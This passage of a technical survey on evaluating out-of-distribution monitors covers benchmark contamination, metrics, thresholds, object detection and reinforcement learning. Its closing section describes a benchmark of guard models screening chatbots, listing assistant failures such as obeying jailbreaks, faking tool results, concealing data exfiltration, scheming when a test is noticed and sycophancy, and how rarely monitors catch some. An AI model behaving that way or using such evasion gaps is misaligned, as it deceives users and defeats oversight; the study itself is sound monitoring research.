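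Hidden cues can remain even when all the images come from a single source. Krumpl and colleagues cropped the images to between 256 and 1,024 pixels across, depending on the largest object they expected in each class, and then shrank them all to the same size. They therefore shrank large and small objects by different amounts, which could leave differences in sharpness that a monitor might detect.

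### Many datasets or a few clean ones

In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Zhang, Deng and Zheng (2023) assembled 200 public datasets, including medical images, cracks, butterflies and satellite photographs, into a collection called Gbench. They wanted to test whether they could predict a monitor's AUROC on unlabelled data from how clearly its scores fall into two groups. They fitted the prediction on 150 datasets and tested it on the other 50. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, ODIN's AUROC on the 150 datasets ranged from about 57% to 100%, so a benchmark that used only a few of them could make ODIN look nearly perfect or only slightly better than chance. *TASTE* (2026) also reports that detection performance varies substantially between datasets, corruptions and kinds of shift.

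The best argument for using many datasets is that results vary between them. In the tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues, FPR95 varied between OOD datasets with a standard deviation of 12.7 to 16.4 points, depending on the network. Drawing a different 655 images from the same dataset changed it by less than two points. Suppose the standard deviation between datasets is 14 points and the datasets are a random sample of what a monitor will meet. The standard error of the average FPR95 is then 14 / √5 = 6.3 points with five datasets and 1.0 point with 200.

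Averaging over more datasets doesn't correct an error that most of them share. Cleaning 11 popular datasets lowered the average FPR95 by 10.4 points, and averaging over 200 contaminated ones would give a precise figure that is wrong by a similar amount. For example, Gbench includes Tiny ImageNet, which overlaps with CIFAR-10.

Public datasets are not a random sample of the inputs a monitor will receive. On NINCO, MaxLogit improved on the softmax monitor mainly for easy classes and hardly at all for hard ones. A large collection of mostly easy datasets would therefore make MaxLogit look like a clear improvement, even for an application with hard outliers.

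A few clean datasets are better for choosing between monitors, and a large collection is better for finding unexpected failures. If a monitor does unusually badly on one of 200 datasets, a person can look at that dataset's images to see whether the monitor failed or the dataset is flawed, which takes far less work than checking all 200.

### Criteria for choosing a set

The evidence supports these criteria for a team that wants to test a monitor:

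- Look for familiar objects by eye in a random sample. If 400 images contain none, the share in the whole set is very likely below 1%. If the team scores errors, it can keep images with familiar objects as long as it labels them correctly.
- Record the outliers with the same camera and processing as the ID data, and add a control group of familiar objects from the same recording sessions as the outliers. For SMIRK, this could mean placing pedestrians in the same simulated scenes as the traffic cones. A monitor that rejects both is reacting to the scene.
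- Cover a range of difficulty and fix the images before comparing monitors. If one monitor's mistakes determine the selection, add an equal number of images selected with each of the others.
- Give priority to outliers that could plausibly turn up in use, and keep them separate from those used for tuning, as the three-dataset rule requires. A food sorter will meet wood pellets more often than butterflies.
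- Include enough images for the differences that matter. With 655 images and an FPR95 of 65%, the margin of error is almost four points either way, which is more than the gap between the best monitors on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Reducing it to one point would take about 8,700 images, ideally from many classes, because images of the same class tend to fail together.
- Report results by class, and report simple synthetic tests as passes or failures. A monitor that accepts every black image has a fault that a good average should not be allowed to hide.

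## Disagreement over which metrics to report

Researchers have to summarize thousands of alarm scores in a few numbers, and most report AUROC first. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) found that every paper it reviewed included AUROC. Critics object that AUROC averages over every possible threshold, while a deployed monitor uses only one.

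### The case for threshold-free metrics

A researcher who publishes a new monitor doesn't know whether it will be used in a plant-disease app or a car, which need different thresholds. Traub and colleagues argue that a result at one threshold can be highly misleading about a method's general ability, so researchers who want to improve methods need a metric that covers all thresholds. *STOOD-X methodology* (2025) adds that AUROC keeps an arbitrary choice of threshold from biasing the comparison. In the 2021 fault-injection benchmark, for example, ODIN's poor results probably came from a badly set threshold.

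AUROC stays the same when the share of OOD images changes, so researchers can compare results from tests with different mixes of ID and OOD data.

### Equal AUROC, very different monitors

Suppose that Monitor P gives 80% of OOD images a higher alarm score than any ID image but scores the other 20% just like ID images. Monitor Q has the opposite weakness. It gives 80% of ID images a lower score than any OOD image but scores the other 20% just like OOD images. In both cases, a random OOD image outscores a random ID image with probability

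0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90

| | Monitor P | Monitor Q |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| OOD images caught when the monitor rejects 1% of ID images | 80% | 5% |
| OOD images caught when it rejects 5% of ID images | 81% | 25% |
| ID images rejected when it catches 95% of OOD images | 75% | 19% |

P catches most OOD images with hardly any false alarms, so it would suit a car that brakes hard after every alarm. Q would suit a laboratory where a technician can easily check every rejected image.

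FPR95 separates the two monitors, but which one does better depends on which of two definitions is used. With OOD images as the positives (the last row of the table), Q does better, with a rate of 19% to P's 75%. With ID images as the positives, P does better by the same margin. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that some papers don't say which definition they use. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical imaging benchmark, treats OOD images as the positives but defines FPR95 as the false positive rate when 95% of ID data is classified correctly. Taken literally, that rate would always be 5%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) avoids the confusion by giving a formula and noting that other studies use the opposite definition.

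The two versions also differ in whether an engineer could use the threshold. Setting it to accept 95% of ID images requires only ID data, but setting it to catch 95% of OOD images requires the test outliers, which nobody has before deployment. *What Information Matters?* (2026) is therefore misleading when it lists FPR95 among threshold-independent metrics. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, points out that the 95% level is also arbitrary. A system that can tolerate only 1% false alarms needs a result at that false-alarm rate.

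### When outliers are rare

The monitor in the background example detected 900 of 1,000 OOD images and wrongly rejected 50 of 1,000 ID images. Suppose it receives 10,000 images in use, of which 1% are OOD, and its error rates stay the same.

| | 50% OOD | 1% OOD |
|---|---|---|
| True positives / false negatives | 900 / 100 | 90 / 10 |
| False positives / true negatives | 50 / 950 | 495 / 9,405 |
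| True positive rate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Precision | 0.947 | 0.154 |
| MCC | 0.85 | 0.36 |

With prevalence π, the general formula for precision is

precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]

When 1% of inputs are out-of-distribution, about five out of six alarms are false. The false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.9% for half of the alarms to be genuine.

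The same problem arises when researchers score monitors on how well they catch a network's errors. If the network is 99% accurate in ordinary conditions, only 1% of its predictions are errors.

The difference between P and Q is much larger when outliers are rare. If 1% of inputs are OOD, P can catch 80% of the outliers without a false alarm, whereas Q's precision is below 5% at every threshold. *What Information Matters?* warns that AUROC can be overly optimistic in such cases. AUROC is still correct as a probability, but readers may wrongly take a high value to mean that most alarms are genuine.

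AUPRC does show the difference. It is 0.81 for P and 0.05 for Q when 1% of the images are OOD, compared with 0.94 and 0.83 when half are. Because AUPRC changes with prevalence, a value means little unless the prevalence is also given. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* therefore reports it separately for each prevalence. AUPRC also doesn't always add much to AUROC. In *AnomalyClaw* (2026), a study of visual anomaly detection, the two had a correlation of 0.93 across 12 kinds of images.

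### AUTC and the gap between scores

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues have a different complaint about AUROC. Two monitors can both have a perfect AUROC even if one leaves a wide gap between ID and OOD scores and the other a tiny one. The wide gap is safer, they argue, because a slightly misplaced threshold would do no harm. They propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which requires scores between 0 and 1. To calculate it, they plot the false positive rate and the false negative rate against the threshold and average the two areas:

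AUTC = (AUFPR + AUFNR) / 2

A lower AUTC is better. A monitor that scores every ID image 0 and every OOD image 1 has an AUTC of 0, and one that assigns random scores has 0.5.

AUTC is simpler than it looks. An ID image with a score of 0.3 is a false positive at every threshold up to 0.3, so it adds 0.3 to the total that makes up the first area. AUFPR is therefore the average ID score, and AUFNR is 1 minus the average OOD score, which gives

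AUTC = ½ × [1 − (average OOD score − average ID score)]

The metric thus depends only on two averages, not on how much the scores overlap. If every ID image scores 0.45 and every OOD image 0.55, a threshold of 0.5 makes no mistakes, but the AUTC is a poor 0.45. If 80% of ID images score 0 and 20% score 1, with the reverse for OOD images, the AUTC is a better 0.20, although the monitor misclassifies about a fifth of the images at any threshold between 0 and 1. Stretching the perfect monitor's scores from 0.45–0.55 to 0–1 would improve its AUTC from 0.45 to 0 without changing any decisions. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC is sensitive to such transformations.

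Their own experiment shows the consequences by comparing ODIN with SNGP, a network designed to be less certain about images far from its training data. Both used CIFAR-10 as ID data, and all values are percentages.

| OOD data | AUROC: ODIN | AUROC: SNGP | AUTC: ODIN | AUTC: SNGP | OOD accepted with 95% of ID accepted: ODIN | The same: SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.1 | 97.4 | 33.6 | 26.4 | 4.3 | 14.1 |
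| LSUN (scenes) | 97.9 | 99.1 | 35.2 | 16.1 | 11.4 | 5.0 |
| House numbers | 89.9 | 99.1 | 40.4 | 18.3 | 50.9 | 5.0 |

On Tiny ImageNet, AUTC ranks SNGP above ODIN, although SNGP misses three times as many OOD images at the same false alarm rate. On all three datasets, AUROC gives the higher rank to the monitor that misses fewer OOD images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues leave open whether a wider gap between in-distribution and OOD scores makes monitors more reliable in practice.

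Their advice on thresholds is more useful than the metric. Benchmarks often choose a new threshold for each OOD dataset, but a deployed monitor can't adjust its threshold to outliers it hasn't encountered. They recommend a single threshold for all OOD datasets, set on ID data or on separate outliers. The two approaches can give very different error rates. With a threshold chosen for house numbers, ODIN wrongly accepts 18.5% of them and wrongly rejects 18.5% of ID images. With the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, it wrongly accepts half of the house numbers.

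### Areas under the risk-coverage curves

AUROC also ignores how often the classifier is wrong, whereas AURC and AUGRC score the classifier and monitor together. If c is coverage, then

AURC = ∫₀¹ P(wrong, given accepted) dc

AUGRC = ∫₀¹ P(wrong and accepted) dc

On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found that DeepGamblers, which trains a classifier with an extra option to abstain, had a worse AURC than a classifier with Monte Carlo dropout, even though it was more accurate and better at separating its errors from its correct predictions. The main cause was AURC's sensitivity to a handful of very confident errors among the 446 that DeepGamblers made.

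This cannot happen with AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, because it depends only on the accuracy a and on AUROC_f, the AUROC for separating errors from correct predictions:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f) × a × (1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)²

For example, a classifier with 90% accuracy and an AUROC_f of 0.85 has an AUGRC of 0.0185. Raising AUROC_f to 0.90 would lower this to 0.0140, and raising accuracy to 92% would lower it to 0.0142. A team could use this calculation to decide whether to improve the classifier or the monitor.

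It also follows from the formula that AUGRC ranks monitors of the same unchanged classifier exactly as AUROC_f does, so P and Q would tie again if they were detecting errors instead of OOD images. AUGRC fixes the flaw in AURC, but the objection that a deployed monitor has one threshold still applies. Traub and colleagues suggest restricting the area to the relevant range of coverage, and they still use the error rate among accepted predictions for systems whose threshold is known. A doctor could use that rate to tell a patient how likely an accepted diagnosis is to be wrong.

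### Which data to use for setting the threshold

The best threshold depends on the prevalence π and on how costly the two kinds of mistake are. If a missed outlier costs k times as much as a false alarm, the expected cost per image at threshold λ is

cost(λ) = π × k × FNR(λ) + (1 − π) × FPR(λ)

where FNR is the false negative rate. At 1% OOD, with the best threshold for each, P is cheaper than Q as long as a miss costs less than 99 times as much as a false alarm. Above that, Q is cheaper. Safety Gain, which uses the consequences for the whole system, is a more detailed way to make this trade-off.

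The rates FNR(λ) and FPR(λ) have to be estimated on a set of images, and Dang and colleagues compared four such sets. They applied four monitors to six networks and tested each combination on nine threats (the novelties, covariate shifts and attacks that Guérin's group had used), which gave 216 cases. They counted an alarm as correct if the network had made an error. They always tested on new images, half of the ID set and half of the target threat.

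| Data for setting the threshold | Result |
|---|---|
| ID images and the target threat | Best |
| ID images, the target threat and the eight other threats | No better than leaving out the target threat |
| ID images and the eight other threats | Worse than ID images alone or equal to them, with the better tuning goal for each |
| ID images only | The best choice if the threat is unknown |

The tuning goal mattered too. Dang and colleagues tried F1, after balancing the number of errors and correct predictions, and the g-mean:

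g-mean = √[TPR × (1 − FPR)]

Monitors tuned for F1 caught more errors, while those tuned for the g-mean raised fewer false alarms. With only in-distribution images, the g-mean was the better metric to optimize.

Examples of other threats don't help to set the threshold. Dang and colleagues suggest this is because a varied collection contains strange images that the network gets right and nearly normal ones that it gets wrong, which spreads out the scores of both correct predictions and errors. The resulting threshold suits no single threat. They conclude that using threshold-free metrics, or thresholds tuned on data like the test data, may have made earlier evaluations too favourable.

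In the same study, tuning for the g-mean gave better F1 and g-mean scores than the common rule of accepting 95% of correct predictions, but the 95% rule gave higher precision and fewer false alarms. The better g-mean is unsurprising, since that was the tuning goal. The comparisons consist of ranks and p-values, so they don't show how large the gains were.

The g-mean isn't always a sensible goal either. P and Q both reach a best g-mean of 0.894, but at that value P misses 20% of OOD images and Q rejects 20% of ID images. Tuning on ID images alone also requires the network to misclassify enough of them. On half of the CIFAR-10 test set, a network with 93% accuracy makes about 350 errors, but one with 99.9% accuracy makes only five.

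Small samples make low false positive rates especially uncertain. If a threshold is set to reject 1% of 1,000 ID images, only ten images determine its position, and the true false positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, propose raising the measured false positive rates enough to be 99% sure that none is too low, then recalculating AUROC. On OpenOOD, this usually lowers AUROC by one to two points. KNN, for instance, falls from 90.7 to 89.7 on near OOD for CIFAR-10.

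That is more than the margin by which many new methods beat older ones. But the correction lowers most monitors' scores by similar amounts, so it matters more for a safety claim about one monitor than for a ranking of several. It also accounts only for the random choice of ID images, not for the choice of OOD dataset, which can change results far more.

### Comparing monitors across many datasets

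Researchers who test on dozens of datasets need a way to decide whether one monitor is better overall. The 2021 benchmark by Ferreira and colleagues used the Friedman test, which ranks the monitors on each dataset and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. The Nemenyi test then compares pairs. With k monitors and N datasets, two average ranks differ significantly if the gap exceeds

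critical difference = q × √[k(k + 1) / (6N)]

where q comes from a table. For three monitors on 79 datasets at the 5% level, q is 2.34 and the critical difference is 0.37.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two monitors at a time. The test sorts the datasets by the size of the difference between the monitors, gives the smallest difference rank 1, and adds up the ranks in favour of each monitor. Larger differences count for more, but how much more depends only on their rank.

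These methods can disagree, for example when Monitor X beats Monitor Y by 0.01 AUROC on seven datasets but loses by 0.30 on the other three.

- By average rank, X wins with 1.3 against 1.7.
- In the Wilcoxon test, the ranks add up to 28 for X and 27 for Y, so the two are practically equal.
- By average AUROC, Y wins by 0.083.

An engineer would probably choose Y, because the three large losses could be dangerous and the seven small gains hardly matter. Traub and colleagues found a similar conflict in real results, where some monitors had a worse average rank than a neighbour that they significantly beat in the Wilcoxon test. They advise against choosing a monitor by rank alone.

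Significance tests have other pitfalls. Comparing six equally good monitors in pairs takes 15 tests, which, if independent, would have a 54% chance of producing at least one false positive at the 5% level. Traub and colleagues used the Holm correction, which sets stricter limits when there are many tests, but they ran the tests on 500 random resamples of the same test images. Drawing more resamples can make even a tiny difference significant, so their results show that the rankings are stable on those images, not that the differences matter. The 216 cases of Dang and colleagues are not independent either, because they involve only six networks.

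Even a well-tested detector that ranks first overall may be the wrong choice for a particular application. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) finds that the best detector changes with the in-distribution data. Publishing results for every dataset lets engineers look up those for the conditions closest to their own.

### Speed, memory and delay

A monitor is useless if its alarm comes too late, even if it detects everything. Ferreira and colleagues measured the average time per image on a laptop processor. They also measured memory use for a traffic-sign classifier that itself took up 2 to 4.3 MB.

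| Monitor | Time per image | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 25 ms | 1.5 MB |
| Outside-the-Box | 53 ms | 6.4 MB |
| ALOCC | 222 ms | 98.9 MB |

A camera taking 30 pictures per second produces one every 33 ms, so only ODIN could keep up on that laptop. In 222 ms, a car at 50 km/h travels about three metres. The times are only a rough guide, since each monitor used a different software library. A real-time system must also meet its deadline on every image, so the slowest case matters more than the average. ALOCC needs so much memory because it stores a separate 2.3 MB model for each of the 43 classes. With 1,000 classes it would need 2.3 GB.

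When a fault develops over time, the monitor may also need many inputs before it raises an alarm. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) measures this delay in a simulated lunar lander steered by a trained network. Nine kinds of fault begin at step 166 of 500, and a detector that never responds gets the maximum delay of 334 steps. PEDM, which compares the lander's movements with a learned model's predictions, had the best average AUROC (0.874) and the best FPR95, but it was the slowest of eight detectors, with an average delay of 272 steps. A detector based on simple statistics of recent measurements had an AUROC of 0.839 and a delay of 49 steps.

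PEDM was slow to detect faults because its threshold was the highest score from a set of normal flights. Its scores during a fault were usually higher than at the same moment of a normal flight, which is enough for a good AUROC, but they often took a long time to pass the threshold. A lower threshold would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms. Delay should therefore be reported with the false alarm rate, since a detector that raises an alarm at every step has a delay of 0.

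The same benchmark shows that AUROC can mislead for time series. One detector, based on how quickly similar movements diverge, had an AUROC of 0.901 when the test compared scores from before and after the fault began. But its scores also rose during normal flights, where the same comparison gave 0.812. When the test compared faulty and normal flights at the same time step, the AUROC fell to 0.539, close to chance.

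### Which metric answers which question

| Question | Metric | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the score separate the two groups in general? | AUROC | Results for each dataset |
| How much does the monitor catch at a tolerable false alarm rate? | TPR at a fixed FPR, such as 1% | The data used to set the threshold |
| How many alarms are genuine? | Precision | The prevalence expected in use |
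| Which combination of classifier and monitor lets fewer errors through, over all thresholds? | AUGRC | Accuracy and AUROC_f |
| How likely is an accepted prediction to be wrong? | Error rate among accepted predictions | Coverage |
| How much does a misplaced threshold matter? | FPR and FNR plotted against the threshold | The chosen threshold |
| Does the monitor make the system safer? | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard and Availability Cost |
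| Does the alarm come in time? | Slowest processing time, detection delay | The hardware and the false alarm rate |

Someone who proposes a new monitor for general use can reasonably lead with AUROC if they also report a result at a low false positive rate alongside it. The developers of a system like SMIRK should start from the number of false alarms they can tolerate per hour of driving. At ten images per second, even a false positive rate of 0.1% means 36 false alarms an hour, so they would learn very little from results at a 5% rate.

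## Whether the designs carry over to other tasks

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classification, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls the primary testbed for this research. A monitor moves easily from one kind of classifier to another. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) turned Outside-the-Box into a graded score based on how many hidden values leave their box, or by how much. To use it on a vision transformer, they only had to choose which hidden values to read. On near-OOD data for ImageNet-1K, it reached an AUROC of 82.3, against 80.1 for the best older monitor they tested. Moving a monitor to a new task is harder, because the benchmark has to change too.

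### Object detection: known objects in "unknown" images

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives each box a class and a confidence. Li, Motamedi and colleagues (2026) point out in *UNI-OOD* that most image-level monitors assume a single dominant object. In object detection, however, the monitor has to accept or reject every box. The pedestrian and runway studies also monitored detectors, but scored whole frames or images.

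The standard benchmark comes from the 2022 paper on VOS, a method that retrains a detector with artificial outliers. Its ID datasets are PASCAL VOC (everyday photographs, 20 classes) and BDD100K (driving scenes). The OOD images come from two large photo collections, MS-COCO and OpenImages, and are not supposed to contain any known class. The benchmark therefore gives every box the label of its image, ID or OOD.

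Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, checked this assumption by running a detector with more than 500 classes on the benchmark's 1,852 OpenImages pictures. Only 104 pictures (5.6%) contained known objects, but these 220 objects made up about 13% of everything detected in the OOD set. The known objects raised FPR95, here the share of OOD boxes accepted when the monitor accepts 95% of ID boxes, by 9.85 points for PASCAL VOC and 5.58 for BDD100K. This contamination puts better networks at a disadvantage, as it does with the ImageNet outliers.

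The opposite mistake also occurs. Wu and colleagues estimate that 8.7% of PASCAL VOC test images and 16.5% of BDD100K test images contain an unknown object, such as a camel. If the detector labels the camel as a horse and the monitor rejects it, the benchmark records this correct rejection as a false alarm. In PASCAL VOC, they counted 746 unknown objects and 12,648 known ones. If the detector drew a box around every object, a perfect monitor would reject 5.6% of the "ID" boxes and exceed the 5% limit. The real effect is smaller because detectors ignore many unknown objects.

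They also recommend reporting results without atypical ID objects, such as oddly shaped birds. This lowered KNN's FPR95 from 53.8% to 44.7%, but they identified the atypical objects with a distance-based technique from the paper that introduced KNN. The 44.7% figure therefore excludes many of the images that KNN was bound to get wrong, and a deployed monitor will still encounter atypical objects.

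### Objects that the detector ignores

In object detection, a monitor can only assess the boxes that the detector draws. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) found that a detector trained on BDD100K drew no boxes on 59% of the benchmark's OpenImages pictures. AUROC and FPR95 exclude those pictures.

They checked the OOD images by eye, removed those with people, dining tables and other known classes, and compared the detector's boxes in the remaining images with the labelled positions of unknown objects. Suppose there are 100 such objects, the detector gives 40 of them a known class, and the monitor rejects 30 of those 40 boxes. The monitor has caught 75% of the misclassified boxes, but the unknown recall, the share of unknown objects that the whole system flags, is only 30%. Another 10% pass as known objects, and the detector misses the other 60%.

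The two kinds of score can differ widely. With BDD100K as ID data, LaRD, a monitor that reads a hidden layer, had an AUROC of 97.7 on OpenImages, but monitors of its type flagged only about 9% of the unknown objects there, averaged over several detectors. For PASCAL VOC, Montoya and colleagues also separated near from far OOD objects. Near objects were easier to find than far ones, although the detector also mistook them for known classes more often. In image classification, by contrast, near OOD inputs are harder to detect than far ones. Unknown recall also has the weakness of needing complete labels, since a monitor gets no credit for flagging an unknown object that is unlabelled.

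The two audits differ on whether a detector should ignore unknown objects. Wu and colleagues retrained a detector to treat objects that resemble known classes as background, and they say the ideal number of detections on OOD images is zero. On their near-OOD images for BDD100K, detections fell from 701 to 133, and accuracy on known objects dropped by about one point. Measured by unknown recall, this may not be an improvement. SMIRK brakes only for pedestrians, so it should ignore a traffic cone, but a self-driving car should not ignore a cow on the road, even if its training data had no cows.

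The same experiment shows why a monitor's error rate can mislead when the detector changes. KNN accepted 363 of the original detector's 701 false detections (52%). It accepted 80 of the retrained detector's 133 (60%), so its error rate rose even though the number of errors that reached the user fell by more than three quarters.

### Thresholds for boxes of different sizes

Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, show that a single threshold produces different false alarm rates for different kinds of boxes. They sorted ID boxes into eight groups, by four sizes and by whether the box touches the image edge. At a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, the actual rate ranged from 0.05% to 20.1% across the groups on PASCAL VOC, and from 0 to 36.6% on BDD100K. Small boxes and boxes at the edge had the highest rates. In driving, many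 of these would contain distant pedestrians or vehicles just coming into view.

Mixing the groups also lowers AUROC. Suppose alarm scores for ID boxes average 10 for small boxes and 0 for large ones, with a standard deviation of 1, and OOD boxes score 2 points higher in each group. Within a group, an OOD box outscores an ID box 92% of the time. Across groups, a small OOD box always outscores a large ID box, and a large OOD box never outscores a small ID box. With equal numbers of each,

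AUROC = (0.92 + 0.92 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.71

Their monitor, PLUM, computes a Mahalanobis distance from hidden values inside the box and then ranks the box among n held-out ID boxes from the same group:

u = (1 + number of those boxes that look no more familiar) / (n + 1)

PLUM rejects a box when its u falls below the chosen false alarm rate. For example, a giraffe that the detector labelled as a horse with 96% confidence got a u of 0.002. The false alarm rates in the eight groups narrowed to 0.8–7.5% on PASCAL VOC and 2.6–5.8% on BDD100K. In theory, they would stay below 5% if the held-out boxes were just like the test boxes, but PLUM takes the held-out boxes from the detector's own training images.

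The table gives AUROC in percent on the standard benchmark.

| Monitor | PASCAL VOC / MS-COCO | PASCAL VOC / OpenImages | BDD100K / MS-COCO | BDD100K / OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 83.2 | 81.4 | 75.9 | 77.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 58.0 | 55.4 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| KNN | 84.7 | 82.0 | 90.1 | 90.8 |
| VOS | 89.6 | 85.7 | 86.5 | 88.7 |
| PLUM | 91.5 | 94.5 | 95.1 | 97.5 |

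PLUM and the ordinary Mahalanobis monitor use nearly the same distance. PLUM computes it from an earlier layer, before the parts of the detector that serve only the known classes, and uses grouping to compare similar items with each other. On PASCAL VOC, the earlier layer alone added 15.7 points and the grouping alone added 6.5, but together they added 34.5.

Lee, Park and Kang also ran a control that other detection benchmarks could include. They placed boxes on empty background and checked whether PLUM could still separate ID images from OOD ones. The AUROC was within 6 points of chance for three of the four dataset pairs, but it was 73.5 for PASCAL VOC and OpenImages, so part of PLUM's 94.5 on that pair comes from differences between the photographs rather than the objects.

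### Reinforcement learning: when the alarm comes

In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error to choose actions, and each action affects what it observes next. If an engine sticks, a lander drifts into positions it would never otherwise reach. Editing a recording of a normal flight can't reproduce this. *OOD-RL-Bench*, the lunar lander benchmark, therefore introduces four of its nine faults during flight and adds the other five to recordings afterwards.

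It compares eight monitors. Three measure how unusual the current readings are, using a Mahalanobis distance, an autoencoder or an estimate of how often such readings occurred in normal flights (KDE). PEDM and a second monitor predict the lander's next state and raise an alarm when the predictions are wrong or disagree. The other three use, respectively, statistics over a short window, a running total of deviations (CUSUM) and how quickly similar flights diverge.

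Besides the monitor based on diverging flights, five others had scores that drifted on normal flights, separating late steps from early ones with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.68. *OOD-RL-Bench* addresses this by comparing the faulty flight with a normal one at the same step, a method it calls "matched-time negatives". The two flights start identically but diverge after a live fault, so a monitor may score well by detecting the consequences of the fault instead of the fault itself.

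A benchmark on streaming data also needs to measure timing. An image classifier's test images are separate cases, but a fault in a stream persists, so one early alarm may be enough. Suppose two monitors each flag half of the 334 steps after a fault begins. One flags every second step and so responds almost at once, while the other stays silent for 167 steps and then flags the rest. They have the same true positive rate, but the second monitor's first alarm may come after a crash.

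The table shows, for each fault, the monitor with the best matched-time AUROC and the one with the shortest average delay in steps.

| Fault | Added to | Best monitor (AUROC) | Its delay | Fastest monitor (AUROC) | Its delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Recording | Window statistics (0.999) | 0.1 | The same | 0.1 |
| Sensor dropout | Recording | Window statistics (0.998) | 0.9 | The same | 0.9 |
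| Readings shuffled in time | Recording | Window statistics (0.999) | 0 | The same | 0 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Recording | KDE (0.997) | 0 | Mahalanobis (0.981) | 0 |
| Delayed readings | Recording | PEDM (0.697) | 323 | Window statistics (0.533) | 73 |
| Stuck engine | Live flight | KDE (0.919) | 45 | Mahalanobis (0.889) | 32 |
| Exaggerated movements | Live flight | PEDM (0.927) | 297 | Window statistics (0.899) | 27 |
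| The same, only when the main engine fires | Live flight | PEDM (0.636) | 334 | CUSUM (0.470) | 146 |
| The same, growing gradually | Live flight | PEDM (0.869) | 326 | Window statistics (0.799) | 81 |

For exaggerated movements, the window statistics are the obvious choice, since their AUROC is only 0.03 lower and they respond 270 steps sooner. Some of the other short delays are suspect. CUSUM has the shortest delay on the main-engine fault, but its AUROC there is below chance, so many of its detections may be false alarms that happened to come after the fault began. Most of the monitors set their threshold at a high percentile of normal scores. With a threshold at the 99th percentile, a monitor whose scores didn't respond to the fault would raise an alarm after 100 steps on average, if its scores at successive steps were independent. Delays are only comparable when every monitor has the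 same number of false alarms per normal flight.

The four faults that monitors detect almost perfectly were all added to recordings. In those recordings, the network chose its actions from clean readings, whereas a real lander would react to the faulty ones. The benchmark has also been run on only one trained network in one simulated environment, with 20 flights per fault. Its developers present the results as a worked example.

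### Language models: finding something unfamiliar

Companies use guard models to screen their chatbots' conversations. Testing a guard model on unfamiliar failures is difficult because developers have trained it on vast collections of known ones. A researcher would have to discover several new kinds of failure, and developers would probably add them to the next model's training data.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* avoids the problem by restricting the training data in its benchmark, Misalignment Out Of Distribution (MOOD).

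1. Take a pretrained language model and train a guard model on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. General instruction-following data is also allowed, but no other safety data.
2. Have another language model check samples of the training data for the failures in the test sets. It usually found them in less than 1% of conversations, and most of those were its own mistakes.
3. Set the threshold so that the monitor flags 1% of familiar, safe conversations.
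4. Measure the share of unsafe conversations flagged in each of seven test sets.

Henzinger and colleagues similarly held out some classes as novelties. The separation is less complete here, since the pretraining data probably included descriptions of many of these failures. The researchers argue that guard models learn what counts as unsafe mainly from later training, and the results for the guard model alone support this.

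The table gives the percentage caught with a guard model built on Google's open model Gemma 2 9B. The last column adds both Mahalanobis distance and perplexity.

| Test set | What the assistant does | Guard model | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a prompt designed to get round its safety training | 46.3 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Missing tools | Pretends that a failed or non-existent function worked | 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
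| Hidden tool use | Conceals an action, such as sending out private data | 2.8 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | Writes code with security holes | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | Notices a test and hides long-term plans | 37.1 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user at the expense of the truth | 49.9 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Controlling | Tries to direct the user's life | 82.7 | 87.8 | 89.7 |

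The paper's overall averages, 38.8% for the guard model and 45.7% with both scores, include familiar unsafe conversations, about 91% of which the monitors catch. Over the seven unfamiliar sets alone, the averages are 31.3% and 39.2%. The OOD scores therefore help slightly more than the overall averages suggest, but from a lower starting point, and the monitors rarely catch three of the seven failures. One reason is that perplexity is an average over the whole conversation, so a few odd words about a failed function hardly change it.

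More varied training data helps with only some failures. The researchers trained guard models on six of the sets and tested them on the seventh. To see whether variety itself mattered, they compared these models with the pooled alarms of six guard models that had each seen one extra set. Joint training worked much better for hidden tool use and scheming but made little difference for most other failures.

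MOOD uses unfamiliar data but counts an alarm as correct only if the conversation is unsafe, much as Guérin's group recommends for classifiers. To measure how often unfamiliar but harmless input causes false alarms, it includes 500 safe conversations translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but with the Mahalanobis score added, it flagged 98.4%. If 2% of safe conversations were like this, the overall false alarm rate would rise from 1% to 2.9%. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the data used for the Mahalanobis score cut the 98.4% to 7.6%. This fix takes few examples, but someone has to notice the problem first, and other kinds of harmless unfamiliar input will need their own examples.

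### What transfers and what has to be made anew

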